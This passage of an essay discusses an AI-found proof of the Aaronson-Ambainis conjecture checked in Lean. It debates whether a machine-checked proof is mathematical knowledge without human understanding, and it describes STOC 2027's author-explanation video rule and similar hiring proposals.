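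The startup PSI (Physical Superintelligence) found the proof with a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. The system completed the proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan had proved a special case by themselves in August, so they were well placed to read the full proof. They worked through it, sent comments and wrote a shorter account for other experts.

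Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He believed it because of the Lean certificate and because other experts had understood it. The field can therefore justify the proof and train successors to understand it, even though Aaronson could not yet do either.

Aaronson could still correct people who misused the result. A computer scientist had told 137,000 followers on social media that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson explained that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he had never expected to exist, and does not affect the best-known quantum algorithms. The Lean certificate could not have revealed this mistake, because the mistake was about what the theorem means.

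### Is a checked proof knowledge enough?

One view is that a theorem becomes part of mathematical knowledge once a computer has checked it and people or machines are using it. Human mathematicians have always relied on proofs they couldn't follow. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding several famous results in his own field and relied on the authors and, he hoped, other readers. If he still knows that these theorems are true, he can presumably also know one that Lean has checked, since Lean's kernel is probably less likely than a tired referee to miss a gap.

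This view fits Bird's account of what communities know, which requires checks, access and use but doesn't require anyone to have the result in mind. According to the Lean website, Kim Morrison has launched a public registry of Lean-verified mathematics, which may improve access. The view also fits Vaesen's suggestion that artifacts might produce knowledge by themselves.

The other view is that mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, and use proofs to do so. In 1985 Fortnow's adviser, Michael Sipser, asked him to read a handwritten manuscript of a difficult proof. Fortnow spent many hours on it until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He really understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

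Fortnow in 1985 was in much the same position as Lean is now. He could confirm each step, so he had excellent grounds for saying that the theorem was true, and it would be odd to deny that he knew it. But he couldn't have said which steps mattered or where else the method might work. Mathematicians need to know both to adapt a proof to a new problem or teach it. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", and they seem to have had something similar in mind.

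So the two views differ more over what mathematics is for than over knowledge. A checked proof is enough for someone to know that a theorem is true, at least if they understand the statement. Understanding why it is true is a further achievement, and for most of the new theorems no human has managed it yet.

Whether that human is necessary is a separate question. Aaronson argues that if mathematicians understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers, they could do many new things with them. But he admits that this is a reason to keep human understanding central only for people who aren't willing to leave the understanding to AI too. The evidence so far is mixed. PSI's system improved its own result twice after finding the first proof, and an AI model answered Moshkovitz's questions about a paper she couldn't otherwise read. But people have learned most from proofs that specialists rewrote for other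 people.

The strongest reason to keep some human understanding is that even someone who cares only about truth needs to know whether a formal statement in Lean says what was meant. A person can judge that only if they understand the definitions. An AI could compare the code with the paper, but if it misread both in the same way, finding that they matched would prove little. For this purpose people need to understand the statements, which are usually much shorter than the proofs. Leech and colleagues note that the statement of one major result on the way to the Riemann hypothesis takes nine lines and uses a definition from Lean's standard library, whereas the paper that proves it is 199 pages long.

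### Requiring an author who can explain

Some institutions are trying to make sure that each result has at least one human who understands it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. The programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five.

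In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) recommends a similar proposal for hiring, made by a group of theory faculty. Departments would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and any number of earlier ones. They would also test more thoroughly than before how well the candidate understands these works, for instance in a blackboard talk. Fortnow doubts that written evidence would be enough, because candidates will word statements about their AI use carefully once committees start judging them on those statements, and AI seems to be writing many of the recommendation letters.

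The video rule makes explaining a proof part of publishing it, much as checking a bearing was part of the plotter's job on the *Palau*. It is a fairly weak test, since an author could rehearse an AI-written script and viewers can't ask follow-up questions. A blackboard talk is harder to fake but takes up more of other people's time. Still, an author who has learned a proof well enough to explain it knows it, no matter who or what found it first.

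The rule also lets other people learn from the videos, if they watch them. By November the conference's public list had 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 at earlier meetings. If each video lasted ten minutes, watching them all would take more than 270 hours.
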